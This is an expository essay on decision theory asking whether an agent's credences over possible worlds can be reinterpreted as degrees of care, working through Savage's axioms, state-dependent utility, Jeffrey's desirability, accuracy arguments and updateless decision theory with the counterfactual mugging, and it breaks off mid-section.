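# Can an agent's uncertainty be fully replaced by preferences over possible worlds?

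## What would it mean to replace uncertainty with preference?

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person) should choose, given what it believes and wants. In the standard account, an uncertain agent assigns a probability to each possibility and a utility to each result. For each act, it multiplies the utility of the result in each possibility by that possibility's probability, then adds up the products. It chooses the act with the highest total. The probabilities represent its uncertainty and the utilities represent its preferences. Some writers have proposed that the probabilities represent preferences too, and that they measure how much the agent cares about what happens in each possibility rather than how strongly it believes in that possibility.

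A possible world is a complete way things could be, including its whole history. Rain falls on a given street at noon tomorrow in a great many possible worlds that differ in other ways, so decision theorists usually group worlds into coarser states such as "rain" and "dry". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the statistician Leonard Savage's scheme, which separates states, outcomes and acts. States are the features of the world that the agent has beliefs about but cannot control. Outcomes are the good or bad things that matter to the agent, and its desires are about these. An act assigns an outcome to every state.

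A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In an example from the EA Forum Wiki's *Credence*, someone whose evidence all points to a 73% chance of rain should have a credence of 0.73 in rain. Many people connect credences with bets. David Matolcsi writes in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) that if he trusts a 37% forecast of rain, he will bet on rain at odds that imply 30% and refuse at odds that imply 40%.

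Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Setting Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would represent the same preferences, because the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

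The expected utility of an act *a* is then a sum over worlds:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*w*) × *u*(*a*, *w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the agent's credence in world *w*, and *u*(*a*, *w*) is the utility of what *a* leads to in that world.

An agent's prior is the set of weights it gives to possible worlds before it has observed anything. No living person is in that position, but a simplified example can show how a prior works. A woman wakes with the curtains drawn and sorts the day's possible worlds into four groups. She gives 0.24 to a dark morning sky followed by rain, 0.06 to a clear sky followed by rain, 0.16 to a dark sky and a dry day, and 0.54 to a clear sky and a dry day. Her credence in rain is therefore 0.24 + 0.06, or 0.3. Then she opens the curtains and sees a dark sky. Under the rule of conditionalization, she should drop every world that the observation excludes and scale up the remaining weights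 until they sum to 1. The dark-sky groups have a total weight of 0.40, so her credence in rain rises to 0.24/0.40, or 0.6.

If an agent always learns in this way, its prior and its observations determine all its later credences. Anyone who wants to reinterpret those credences as something else therefore mainly has to reinterpret the prior.

### The umbrella, described twice

Before the curtains open, rain has probability 0.3. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to her if it rains and 8 if it stays dry (she has to carry it). Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The upper half of the table shows the calculation with these numbers. In the lower half, both probabilities are 0.5, and the utilities are multiplied by 0.6 for rain and 1.4 for dry weather.

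| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original probabilities* | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| *Reset probabilities* | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take the umbrella | 3.6 | 11.2 | 7.4 |
| Leave it | 0 | 14 | 7.0 |

Suppose one woman thinks rain is fairly unlikely. Another thinks there is an even chance of rain, but she values each outcome in the rain less than the first woman does, and each outcome in the dry more, so that each option has exactly the same expected value for both women. Both take an umbrella, for what look like different reasons.

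The multipliers are the old probabilities divided by the new ones: 0.3/0.5 for rain and 0.7/0.5 for dry weather. Edward Elliott gives the general method in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Any new probabilities will work if every state that had some chance before still has some, and if each utility is multiplied by the ratio of its state's old probability to its new one. The new probabilities can even reverse which state is more likely. If the probability of rain becomes 0.9, the rain utilities are divided by 3 and the dry ones multiplied by 7. The totals are still 7.4 and 7.0, but the woman is now almost certain of rain and cares far more about what happens if it stays dry.

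This rescales the utilities by different factors in the rain and in the dry, whereas doubling every utility in the table would only change the unit of measurement. Economists and philosophers call such a utility function state-dependent, because the same outcome can be worth different amounts in different states.

If the multipliers stay attached to the worlds, the two women still rank the acts in the same way after learning something new. After both conditionalize on a dark sky, the first has a credence of 0.6 in rain, and her totals are 6.8 with the umbrella and 4.0 without it. The second has a credence of about 0.78, and her totals are about 5.29 and 3.11. The rankings match because each of the second woman's totals is seven ninths of the first woman's.

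In the lower half of the table, the two 0.5s scale everything equally, so they don't affect which total is larger. Removing them doubles the totals to 14.8 and 14.0 and leaves no probabilities in the calculation. The remaining weights, 0.6 and 1.4, are in the ratio 3 to 7, the same as the original probabilities. One could equally well leave the upper half unchanged and interpret 0.3 and 0.7 as shares of the agent's concern rather than degrees of belief. Weights interpreted this way form a caring measure.

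Ordinary bets also mix belief and value. Matolcsi considers measuring someone's credence in hyperinflation by asking whether they would prefer one dollar if there is no hyperinflation or ten dollars if there is. But ten dollars won't buy much during hyperinflation, so the answer depends on the worth of the prize as well as the chance of getting it. He then tries a prize whose worth should not vary with the economy, a happy planet appearing far away. He finds that this works for bets on hyperinflation and rain but fails for stranger questions, such as whether we live in a simulation, where it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it.

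### Three claims

Readers can easily draw conclusions from the umbrella table that it does not support. "Replacing uncertainty with preference" can refer to at least three different claims.

Identification concerns whether the evidence can show which of the two descriptions is correct, and an agent's choices alone cannot. Arithmetic shows this for the umbrella, and Elliott's recipe extends the result to any finite set of states. Lyle Zynda had already made a related point in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), which shows that the preferences that fit an ordinary probability function also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In his example, each probability *p* becomes 9*p* + 1, and a small change to the rule for calculating expected utility keeps the preferences the same. The representation theorems of decision theory, which derive a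 probability and a utility function from preferences, avoid this ambiguity only by assuming something about how utility behaves across states.

Elimination is the claim that one could build or fully describe an agent without credences. Building one is easy in a toy case. A program that stores the products 1.8 and 5.6 for taking the umbrella, and 0 and 7.0 for leaving it, will pick the umbrella, and nothing in it corresponds to a belief about the weather. But the program can't value a new act, such as wearing a raincoat, because that requires the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 as separate numbers. A practical version of elimination therefore keeps these numbers but changes what they are for.

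Identification does not settle whether people are like this. Constructivists, in Elliott's terms, take preferences as fundamental and treat a probability function as a device for summing them up, so they think the two halves of the umbrella table describe the same woman. Realists think that credences are psychological states that help to cause preferences. Elliott is a realist, and he argues that the halves describe different minds. When two descriptions differ only in notation, as with metres and inches, a single rule converts every number of a given sort. But an outcome worth 10 in the upper half is worth 6 in the lower half if it rains and 14 if it stays dry, and no single rule for converting utilities can turn 10 into both. A single rule does convert Zynda's stretched beliefs, so Elliott counts them as ordinary credences on an unusual scale. If he is right, the two women have different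 beliefs even though they would always make the same choices.

A defender of elimination might reply that once we have explained an agent's choices, we don't need belief to explain anything else. Matolcsi comes close to this view. He suggests that to anticipate an event is to spend time thinking through its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and wasted if it does not. To be surprised is to have spent that time on something else. On this account, both are bets, with attention as the stake. This explains much of what anticipation does, though a realist will say that it doesn't explain why the person made the bet.

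The boldest claim is the metaphysical one, that there is no fact that credences are about. Elimination does not require this claim, since an engineer could build the umbrella program in a world with definite weather. The claim comes from a worry about the prior. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, lists four readings of the weights on possible worlds. On the first, only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. On the second, all the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. On the fourth, all the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. The fourth reading is the only one on which there is no fact that could make the weights right or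 wrong.

Dai leans towards care because the weights look arbitrary on every reading, and values are allowed to be arbitrary in a way that beliefs are not. Before any observation, the weights ought to express total ignorance, yet any definite set of weights contains information, and it is hard to see where an agent with no observations could have got it. But he also saw that treating the weights as values may only add another hard problem to that category, where it might never get solved.

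*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (Matolcsi, 2026) ends up favoring the view that probabilities express how much an agent cares about different possible worlds, despite an obvious objection. If a friend told Matolcsi there was a 50% chance that Bigfoot was in the next room, he would not treat this as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream. The friend seems to be wrong about something. Matolcsi still considers the question of how much to care about which worlds part of his morality, and expects to answer it, if at all, by the same long reflection as the rest of his values.

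### What the agent is unsure of

Uncertainty about rain is uncertainty about which world is actual, and the umbrella recipe applies to it unchanged. Self-locating uncertainty is different, because an agent may know everything about what the world is like and still not know where she is in it. For example, a passenger who knows the whole timetable might wake in a dark carriage with no idea which station the train has just left. Her possible positions all lie in the same world, so weights on whole worlds don't distinguish between them. Anyone who wants to replace her credences with preferences also has to distribute care over places and times within a world.

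Logical uncertainty is even harder to replace with preference. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi may assign a credence of 0.1 to its being a 7. But if the digit is a 4, there is no possible world in which it is a 7, so there is no such world to care about. One of the first commenters on Dai's post objected to the word "possible" for this reason, saying that many things seem possible only because we cannot see everything that follows from what we know.

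### Caring about a world and wishing it actual

Another commenter in the same thread asked a question based on a natural misunderstanding of the idea: if the weights are up to me, why not choose a "wishful thinking" prior and put all the weight on worlds where everything turns out as I like? Dai answered that such a prior presumably doesn't reflect what the commenter cares about. People also care about worlds where things go less well, and want to act to make those worlds better.

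The umbrella example shows the difference between wishing for a world and caring about what happens in it. To wish for a world is to rank it above others. The woman wishes for a dry day because she is better off if it stays dry, whichever act she chooses (8 against 6 with the umbrella, 10 against 0 without it). How much she cares about a state is the weight she gives to the *difference* her act makes there. Taking the umbrella leaves her 6 better off in the rain and 2 worse off in the dry. With weights of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry, that is a gain of 1.8 against a loss of 1.4, so she takes it. Now suppose that rain would also flood her house, with or without an umbrella, and subtract 100 from both rain utilities. She would wish for a dry day much more strongly, but the umbrella would still be ahead by 0.4. If she came to care more about what happens in the rain, the case for the umbrella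 would grow stronger, but she would wish for a dry day just as much. Similarly, a parent may give most of their attention to a child who is ill without wanting the child to be ill.

A large weight magnifies harms as well as benefits. Dai asked the commenter whether, given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, he would start putting all his money into lottery tickets. An agent that cared almost only about the worlds where its ticket wins would do so, and the arithmetic allows such an agent. But wanting to win does not make a person care less about being poor in the other worlds.

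### Where two traditions meet

Updateless decision theory and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics both raise this question. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best according to its prior, so it keeps giving weight to worlds that its observations have ruled out. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch, so someone who knows the physics has no single outcome to be uncertain about. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, accepts that there is no subjective uncertainty in this case and interprets the probabilities as the degrees to which a rational agent cares about each of her future branches. In both cases the agent still needs numbers to multiply its utilities by, but they can no longer be explained in the usual way, as beliefs about which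 one possibility is real. The quantum theorists have an advantage here because each branch has a squared amplitude that doesn't depend on what anyone cares about, while possible worlds in general have no such number.

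## Can choices alone tell a belief from a preference?

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to contradict the umbrella example. If a person's preferences among acts obey seven axioms, exactly one probability function, paired with a utility function, reproduces all those preferences as comparisons of expected utility. So an observer who knew enough about someone's choices could apparently work out their credences without asking them.

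Savage defined probability through bets rather than by asking people which of two events they consider more probable. As Mayo-Wilson recounts in *Savage's Theory* (2013), Savage doubted that people have an intuitive grasp of "more probable to me than", and he didn't see how their answers would relate to their behavior. In Mayo-Wilson's example, someone prefers a donut to celery for breakfast. One act gets them the donut if the euro is worth less than the dollar next year, and another gets them the donut if Americans grow fatter on average next year. Both get them celery otherwise. If they prefer the second act, then by Savage's definition they consider the weight gain more probable than the euro being worth less than the dollar.

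The third and fourth axioms separate belief from value, and most of the others have little to do with it. One of the others requires preferences to be transitive and to cover every pair of acts. Another requires that states in which two acts have the same result make no difference to the choice between them, which allows the worth of an act to be a sum of contributions from separate states. Under the third axiom, someone who prefers a donut to celery must also prefer it supposing that the euro falls, or that any other event happens, unless they are indifferent to everything they could receive in that event. Under the fourth, the prize must not affect which event they bet on. If they would rather bet on American weight gain than on another event when the prize is a donut, they must also prefer that bet when the prize is $100.

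### The man whose wife is ill

In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Even if the man thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, he may prefer a $100 bet on her survival to a $100 bet on a fair coin, because money will mean little to him if she dies. Anyone who inferred his credence in her survival from that preference would overestimate it.

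Savage replied that Aumann had described the outcomes too coarsely. Having $50 and a living wife is a different outcome from having $50 and a dead wife, so the man need not value them equally. But Savage's theory needs constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that one such act would have to yield "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in the states where it fails. Savage told Aumann it might seem grotesque to say that he would not mind being hanged so long as it did not damage his health or reputation, but he thought the theory needed such language. The reply also excludes state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that money is worth different amounts to the healthy and the sick.

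Baccelli calls the husband Mr. Smith and considers four ways he might react to his wife's death. In each case, $*x* is worth *x* to him if she lives.

| Reaction to her death | Worth of $*x* if she dies | His credence that she dies | What Savage's method finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | Contradictory bets; the fourth axiom fails |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 1/3 | Her death ranks below an impossible event; the third axiom fails |
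| Devastated | the same for every *x* | 1/2 | Credence 0; no axiom fails |
| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | Credence 1/3; no axiom fails |

An observer will notice from the cautious Mr. Smith's bets that something other than belief is influencing him. Suppose he has a credence of 0.1 in a more specific piece of good news, such as that his wife survives and is home within a week. A $100 prize on that event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, while the same prize on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the good news. With a $9 prize, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on her death instead, even though his credences haven't changed.

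A dollar is worth half as much to the downhearted man if his wife dies, so he bets exactly like someone who values money equally either way and has a credence of only 1/3 in her death. He satisfies every axiom, yet Savage's method assigns him that credence, which is too low. The axioms can rule out preferences that visibly shift from state to state, but not a utility function that is scaled up or down uniformly in one state.

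### How much freedom is left

Elliott's recipe for resetting the umbrella probabilities works for anyone who maximizes expected utility over a finite set of states. In symbols, let *p*(*s*) be the agent's probability for state *s*, *u*(*s*, *x*) the utility of outcome *x* in that state, and *q*(*s*) any other probabilities, all positive. The new utility function is then:

*v*(*s*, *x*) = *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *x*) / *q*(*s*)

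The *q*(*s*) cancels when *q* multiplies *v*, so every choice stays the same. Adding a different constant *c*(*s*) to the utilities in each state also leaves every choice the same, because it changes the expected utility of all acts by the same amount, Σ *q*(*s*) × *c*(*s*). The flood in the umbrella story added a constant of this kind.

So for any two outcomes *x* and *y*, choices fix the product *p*(*s*) × [*u*(*s*, *x*) − *u*(*s*, *y*)], up to a positive factor shared by all states. This product measures how much it matters to the agent, given its current uncertainty, whether it gets *x* or *y* in state *s*. Choices don't determine how to divide the product into likelihood and importance. Because of the constants, they also don't show which state the agent hopes for.

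*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains that Savage's probability function is unique only if constant acts have constant utility, which his axioms don't imply. Without that assumption, according to Baccelli, an agent's choices can show that its credence in some event is above zero, but not that it finds one event more likely than another.

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example involving currencies. Next year a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. A trader is indifferent between three bets, each paying a dollar in only one of these cases. If a dollar is worth the same to her in all three cases, each has a probability of 1/3. But an observer who counts in yen sees the same bets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen. If a yen is worth the same to her in all three cases, the probabilities must be in the ratio 1/100 to 1/125 to 1/150.

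| Yen to the dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if dollars keep their worth | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability if yen keep their worth | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

Her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms in both currencies, and surely she doesn't change her opinion of the exchange rate when someone else changes the unit of account. Matolcsi tried to settle the matter by finding a good whose worth really is constant, a distant happy planet. But calling a good's worth constant already assumes something about her values, which we were supposed to learn from her choices.

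Weaker axioms don't help tell a belief from a preference. The statistician Herman Rubin looked for axioms weak enough to permit rational behavior that was not Bayesian. In 1987 he reported that his axioms still led to maximizing a weighted sum across states, but gave no way to separate the prior from the utility in that sum.

Some decision theorists accept this and work with the products without separating them into beliefs and preferences. Baccelli calls this response radical, since it gives up on identifying beliefs and aims only to predict behavior. For many purposes in economics, though, the products are enough. If the only reason to talk about credences is to predict choices from a fixed menu, a defender of caring measures doesn't need to separate the two.

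### Ranking news instead of acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory without constant acts, in which the agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. He called this a proposition's desirability. As Schwarz states in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, if *A* and *B* can't both be true, the desirability of "*A* or *B*" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each is given that one of them is true.

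The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998), a talk in Jeffrey's honor, describes its central condition: if an agent prefers *A* to *B* and the two can't both be true, "*A* or *B*" must rank between them. The ranking depends on probability because the value of "*A* or *B*" is a probability-weighted average of their values. Suppose an agent ranks *C* and *D* equally and ranks *E*, which excludes both, lower. If the agent also ranks "*C* or *E*" and "*D* or *E*" equally, the agent gives *C* and *D* the same probability.

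The probabilities still aren't unique. Someone is waiting for a letter from a hospital. It may bring good news or bad news, or it may not come tomorrow at all. Two people could have these attitudes:

| | Good news | No letter | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First person:* probability | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| desirability | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *Second person:* probability | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| desirability | 1/3 | −1/2 | −3 |

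Both people are indifferent between "no letter" and "a letter, good or bad". For the first, the average desirability of a letter is 0, the same as for no letter. For the second, it is (0.375 × 1/3 − 0.125 × 3)/0.5, or −1/2, which is also the same as for no letter. They agree on every other comparison among these possibilities too. Yet the first thinks good and bad news equally likely, while the second thinks good news three times as likely as bad. The second would also find the drop from no letter to bad news three times as large as the rise from no letter to good news.

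Abram Demski pictures this as a rotation in *Probability is real and value is complex*. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin that extends to the right by the proposition's probability, and up or down by its probability times its desirability. The arrow's slope is the desirability, so ranking propositions means ranking slopes. Placing the arrows for *A* and *B* end to end gives the arrow for "*A* or *B*". If all the arrows turn through the same angle, they keep their order and still add up in the same way. Turning the first person's arrows clockwise by about 27 degrees, then enlarging the drawing until the probabilities sum to 1, gives the second person's numbers.

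The values limit how far the arrows can turn. In this example, a turn of 45 degrees would point the arrow for bad news straight down, giving it zero probability. If the values had no upper or lower limit, some arrows would already lie arbitrarily close to straight up and others arbitrarily close to straight down, so no turn would be possible and the probabilities would be unique. The slopes of equally desirable propositions always change together, so their relative probabilities never change.

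This leaves much less freedom than Savage's framework, where any positive *q* would do. But Jeffrey's framework also starts from more information. Nobody gets to choose whether the hospital has good news, so a preference for good news over bad is not a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take preference to be a judgment that explains choices, so they won't mind. An economist who accepts only choices as evidence can't use Jeffrey's extra comparisons.

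### States the agent can influence

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze proposed a remedy that uses only choices. It requires the agent to have some influence over which state comes about. In his example, an archer who is offered $100 for missing the target may miss on purpose, which at first makes his beliefs about his own skill harder to discover. Drèze saw that this influence could also help to discover them.

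Suppose the archer has a credence of 0.6 that he will hit if he aims carefully, and 0.3 if he doesn't. An observer tries to redescribe him by multiplying every probability of a hit by *m* and every probability of a miss by *n*, and dividing the utilities to match. In each case the new probabilities must sum to 1:

0.6*m* + 0.4*n* = 1

0.3*m* + 0.7*n* = 1

The only solution is *m* = *n* = 1, so the redescription fails. With a single way of shooting there would have been one equation, and endlessly many solutions. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves a more general version, in which the agent needs as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. (None of these sets can be a mixture of the others.)

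The proof assumes that exerting influence does not reduce the agent's utility, or reduces it equally whichever way the agent exerts it. More seriously, it assumes that the utility of a hit does not depend on how the archer aimed. If it can depend on this, the observer may use one pair of multipliers for careful shots and another for careless ones, and the problem returns. No choice can test this second assumption. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, treats utility's dependence on the act, like its dependence on the state, as a dimension that the standard axiom systems neglect.

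Even if we grant all this, Drèze's method can't determine Mr. Smith's probabilities for the operation, because he can't influence its outcome. It also can't determine how a prior spreads weight over worlds with different laws of physics, because no one can influence which laws hold.

Baccelli also found that the archer's equations apply to some agents who influence nothing. Suppose someone has a range of credences in rain instead of a single one, and judges each act by the credence in that range that makes it look worst. She uses one probability of rain to judge an umbrella and another to judge an ice cream stall, much as the archer has different probabilities for different shots. If her acts involve enough independent probabilities, her choices determine the whole range. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, likewise finds that utilities and beliefs can often be identified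 when agents don't maximize expected utility. Oddly, then, choices may reveal imprecise credences even though they don't reveal precise ones. It's debatable whether the range represents her beliefs, however, because a wide range could just as well reflect a dislike of uncertainty.

### Asking about cases that can't arise

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead added hypothetical preferences. They would ask Mr. Smith to compare lotteries whose prizes are complete situations, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". The probability of each situation is given, as in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's older theory of lotteries. This is meant to set aside Mr. Smith's own credence and isolate his utility in each state.

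To apply the method to the downhearted man, we ask him to suppose that the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail. He will then give up $1 in the event of success in return for $2 in the event of failure, because a dollar is worth half as much to him if the operation fails. His ordinary bets depend on his own credences instead. If he makes the same trade there, he must think the chances are even. If he thought success three times as likely as failure, he would demand $6 in the event of failure for the same $1. Dividing the rate in his ordinary bets by the rate under the supposition recovers his credences.

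Baccelli shows that this also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands. For the devastated husband, it can show that he ignores bets on his wife's death because nothing would matter to him then, rather than because he thinks her death impossible, but it can't determine his exact credence.

A man who believes the operation has a 50% chance of success can't make the choice he would make if he believed it had a 90% chance. The full theory also requires him to rank lotteries with different chances of success, so he would have to choose between situations in which he believes different things. Baccelli argues that no Bayesian agent ever faces such a choice, and concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices.

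The answers also wouldn't settle whether the recovered weights measure belief or care. Someone who thinks probabilities measure care would interpret "suppose the chances are even" as "suppose you cared equally about both possibilities", and could then do the same division. The result would usefully separate how much he cares about a state from how much money is worth to him in it, but it wouldn't yet separate belief from care.

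### What belief does besides guide choices

Some philosophers think choices are the wrong place to look for beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and wakes with the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him the credences he had before the blow. Meacham and Weisberg remark that one can likewise represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, though it isn't one.

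Such a Holmes would be impossible if having a credence were partly a matter of having the right preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this is an extra assumption about psychology, and that the evidence is against it. People will drive three miles to save ten cents a gallon on gas even when the gas for the trip costs more than they save. Many will leave a room to avoid a cockroach they know is harmless. Fear, memory and perception all affect beliefs or come between beliefs and actions, so Meacham and Weisberg see no reason to think that preferences alone determine what someone believes. If we instead define credences as whatever numbers the theorem produces, everyone who has credences automatically maximizes expected utility, so telling them to maximize it is no longer advice.

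Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a more extreme case in 2007, a Zen monk who has no preferences at all. He seems able to think that rain is unlikely, even though he is indifferent to getting wet. If his credence in rain were simply a degree of care, he could not have one. Edward Elliott defends preference-based accounts of belief in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019). One natural defense is that the monk's credence consists in how he would bet if he came to want something. But he might come to want money equally in all weathers, or only half as much in the rain, and he would bet differently in each case. To infer the right credence from those bets, we would have to specify which desires he acquires, so the defense has the same problem as in Mr. Smith's case.

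Bets can reveal some of a person's beliefs about evidence. Suppose Mr. Smith cares about a scan result only for what it suggests about his wife's survival. We can offer him a bet on a good scan that is void unless she survives. Money is then worth the same to him whatever the scan shows, so the odds he accepts reveal how likely he thinks a good scan is if she is going to live. Say this is 0.8, and a similar bet gives 0.3 if she is going to die. We could then work out his credence in her survival, *r*, if we knew his overall credence in a good scan. If that were 0.6, then 0.8*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.6, and *r* would also be 0.6. But we can't get the 0.6 from an ordinary bet on the scan, because a good scan makes it likelier that he'll collect his winnings in a world where he can enjoy them. We would need another source, such as hospital records that we assume he trusts. His bets show how he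 thinks the evidence bears on each possibility, but they don't reveal the weight he gave each one to begin with, which is what Dai and Matolcsi want to reinterpret.

James Joyce's 1998 argument from accuracy does not rely on bets. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. One measure of a credence's error is the square of its distance from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The total error is 0.49 + 0.25, or 0.74, if it rains, and 0.09 + 0.25, or 0.34, if it stays dry. Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would have errors of 0.72 and 0.32, so they are more accurate whether or not it rains. Joyce proved that, on any of a broad class of accuracy measures, whenever credences break the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate in every possible case.

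This gives a reason for credences to obey those laws that depends only on wanting to be close to the truth. It also addresses the problem Zynda raised with his stretched scale, that choices can't even show that credences obey the laws. It is hard to see how a degree of care could be inaccurate in this sense. A woman who cares more about what happens in the rain hasn't made a mistake if the day turns out dry. But the argument does little to settle which prior to adopt. Credences of 0.3 and 0.7 pass Joyce's test, and so do credences of 0.9 and 0.1, since neither pair is closer to the truth in both kinds of weather.

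Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, uses accuracy arguments like Joyce's as a starting point for the theory of choice. He derives what an agent ought to prefer from probabilities and utilities, whereas Savage derived probabilities from preferences. Easwaran starts with a few cases where it is clear what the agent ought to prefer and extends them with a simple rule. If you ought to prefer one act to a second, and ought to be indifferent between the second and a third, then you ought to prefer the first to the third.

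A coin toss shows how such a chain can work. One bet pays 10 on heads and 5 on tails, and another pays 4 on heads and 9 on tails. Neither bet pays more in both cases. But if heads and tails are equally probable, it seems you should be indifferent to swapping the second bet's prizes, so that it pays 9 on heads and 4 on tails. The first bet pays more than this swapped version whichever way the coin lands, so you should prefer it to the original second bet too. Easwaran adds steps of this kind, checking that none contradicts an earlier one, and recovers every preference that expected utility theory requires, along with some that it doesn't require.

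This approach starts with the agent's credences, so preferences don't have to reveal them. It restores the ordinary thought that a person bets on rain because she expects it. Someone who already accepts that credences are real will find it a more natural foundation than Savage's. It is less likely to persuade someone who thinks the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, because the coin argument works just as well if "equally probable" is replaced with "equally important to you".

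## Why does an updateless agent's probability look like care?

So far, none of an agent's choices have counted against interpreting its weights on possible worlds as beliefs. That interpretation is harder to defend for an agent that follows updateless decision theory, because it gives weight to worlds it knows are not actual and will hand over money because of that weight.

Wei Dai set out the theory in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, containing all its memories and sensory input. It must return an output, Y, which is its decision. Dai models each possible world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. By choosing Y, the algorithm settles how every program that calls S with the input X will continue. It also affects programs that contain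 a copy of S instead of calling S itself, because the copy must return the same output.

Whoever builds the algorithm gives it a list of programs to care about and a utility function over how they all run. If the builder doesn't know which program is our universe, Dai says to specify preferences for all the candidates. As long as what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each will represent those preferences. The probabilities are therefore part of a description of what the agent wants. Dai's algorithm also has a "mathematical intuition", which estimates how the programs would run if the algorithm returned a given output. Those estimates are guesses about the results of computations, and they look much more like ordinary beliefs.

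Dai's first version looked for the best output for the input it had received, and this caused trouble. Suppose two copies of the algorithm receive the inputs 1 and 2, and both do well only if they give different answers. The best answer to 1 then depends on the answer to 2, so the algorithm can't find it by considering 1 alone. In 2010 Dai changed the procedure so that it chooses a whole policy, a rule that gives an output for every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy *f* as:

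EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

Here *E* is one way that all the programs might run, *M*(*f*, *E*) is how likely *E* is if the agent follows policy *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the utility of *E*. The algorithm scores the policies before looking at any input and keeps the one with the highest score. When input X arrives, the algorithm returns whatever that policy prescribes for X, without changing the weights *M*(*f*, *E*).

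If the agent knows how each world would go under each policy, and its preferences about different worlds are independent, the score is the familiar sum with a policy in place of an act:

*V*(*f*) = Σ *p*(*w*) × *u*(*w*, *f*)

### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov had published the standard test case that March, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being who never lies and can predict what people will do, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin fell tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Omega would have given you $10,000 on heads, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game, and you will never meet Omega again.

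| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after updating on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateless agent pays, and Omega doesn't have to be a very good predictor for this to be the better policy. If Omega is right with probability *q* whichever policy the agent has, paying has the higher expected payoff whenever *q* is above 0.505.

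An agent that has updated on tails refuses to pay, even though beforehand it would have wanted to be an agent that pays. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both of the usual theories have this problem: causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence of. Either kind of agent could have protected itself if it had been warned. Nesov suggests a contract under which you lose $1,000 if you don't give Omega its $100, but his story allows no warning.

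He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so it lands tails in nearly all branches of the many-worlds interpretation. The payer therefore can't console herself that many of her counterparts are collecting $10,000 in other branches.

### One weight, two bets

The payer's 0.5 for heads is hard to interpret as a credence, since she knows the coin fell tails. Another bet shows that she has taken this in, so the 0.5 can't be explained by saying that in some sense she hasn't.

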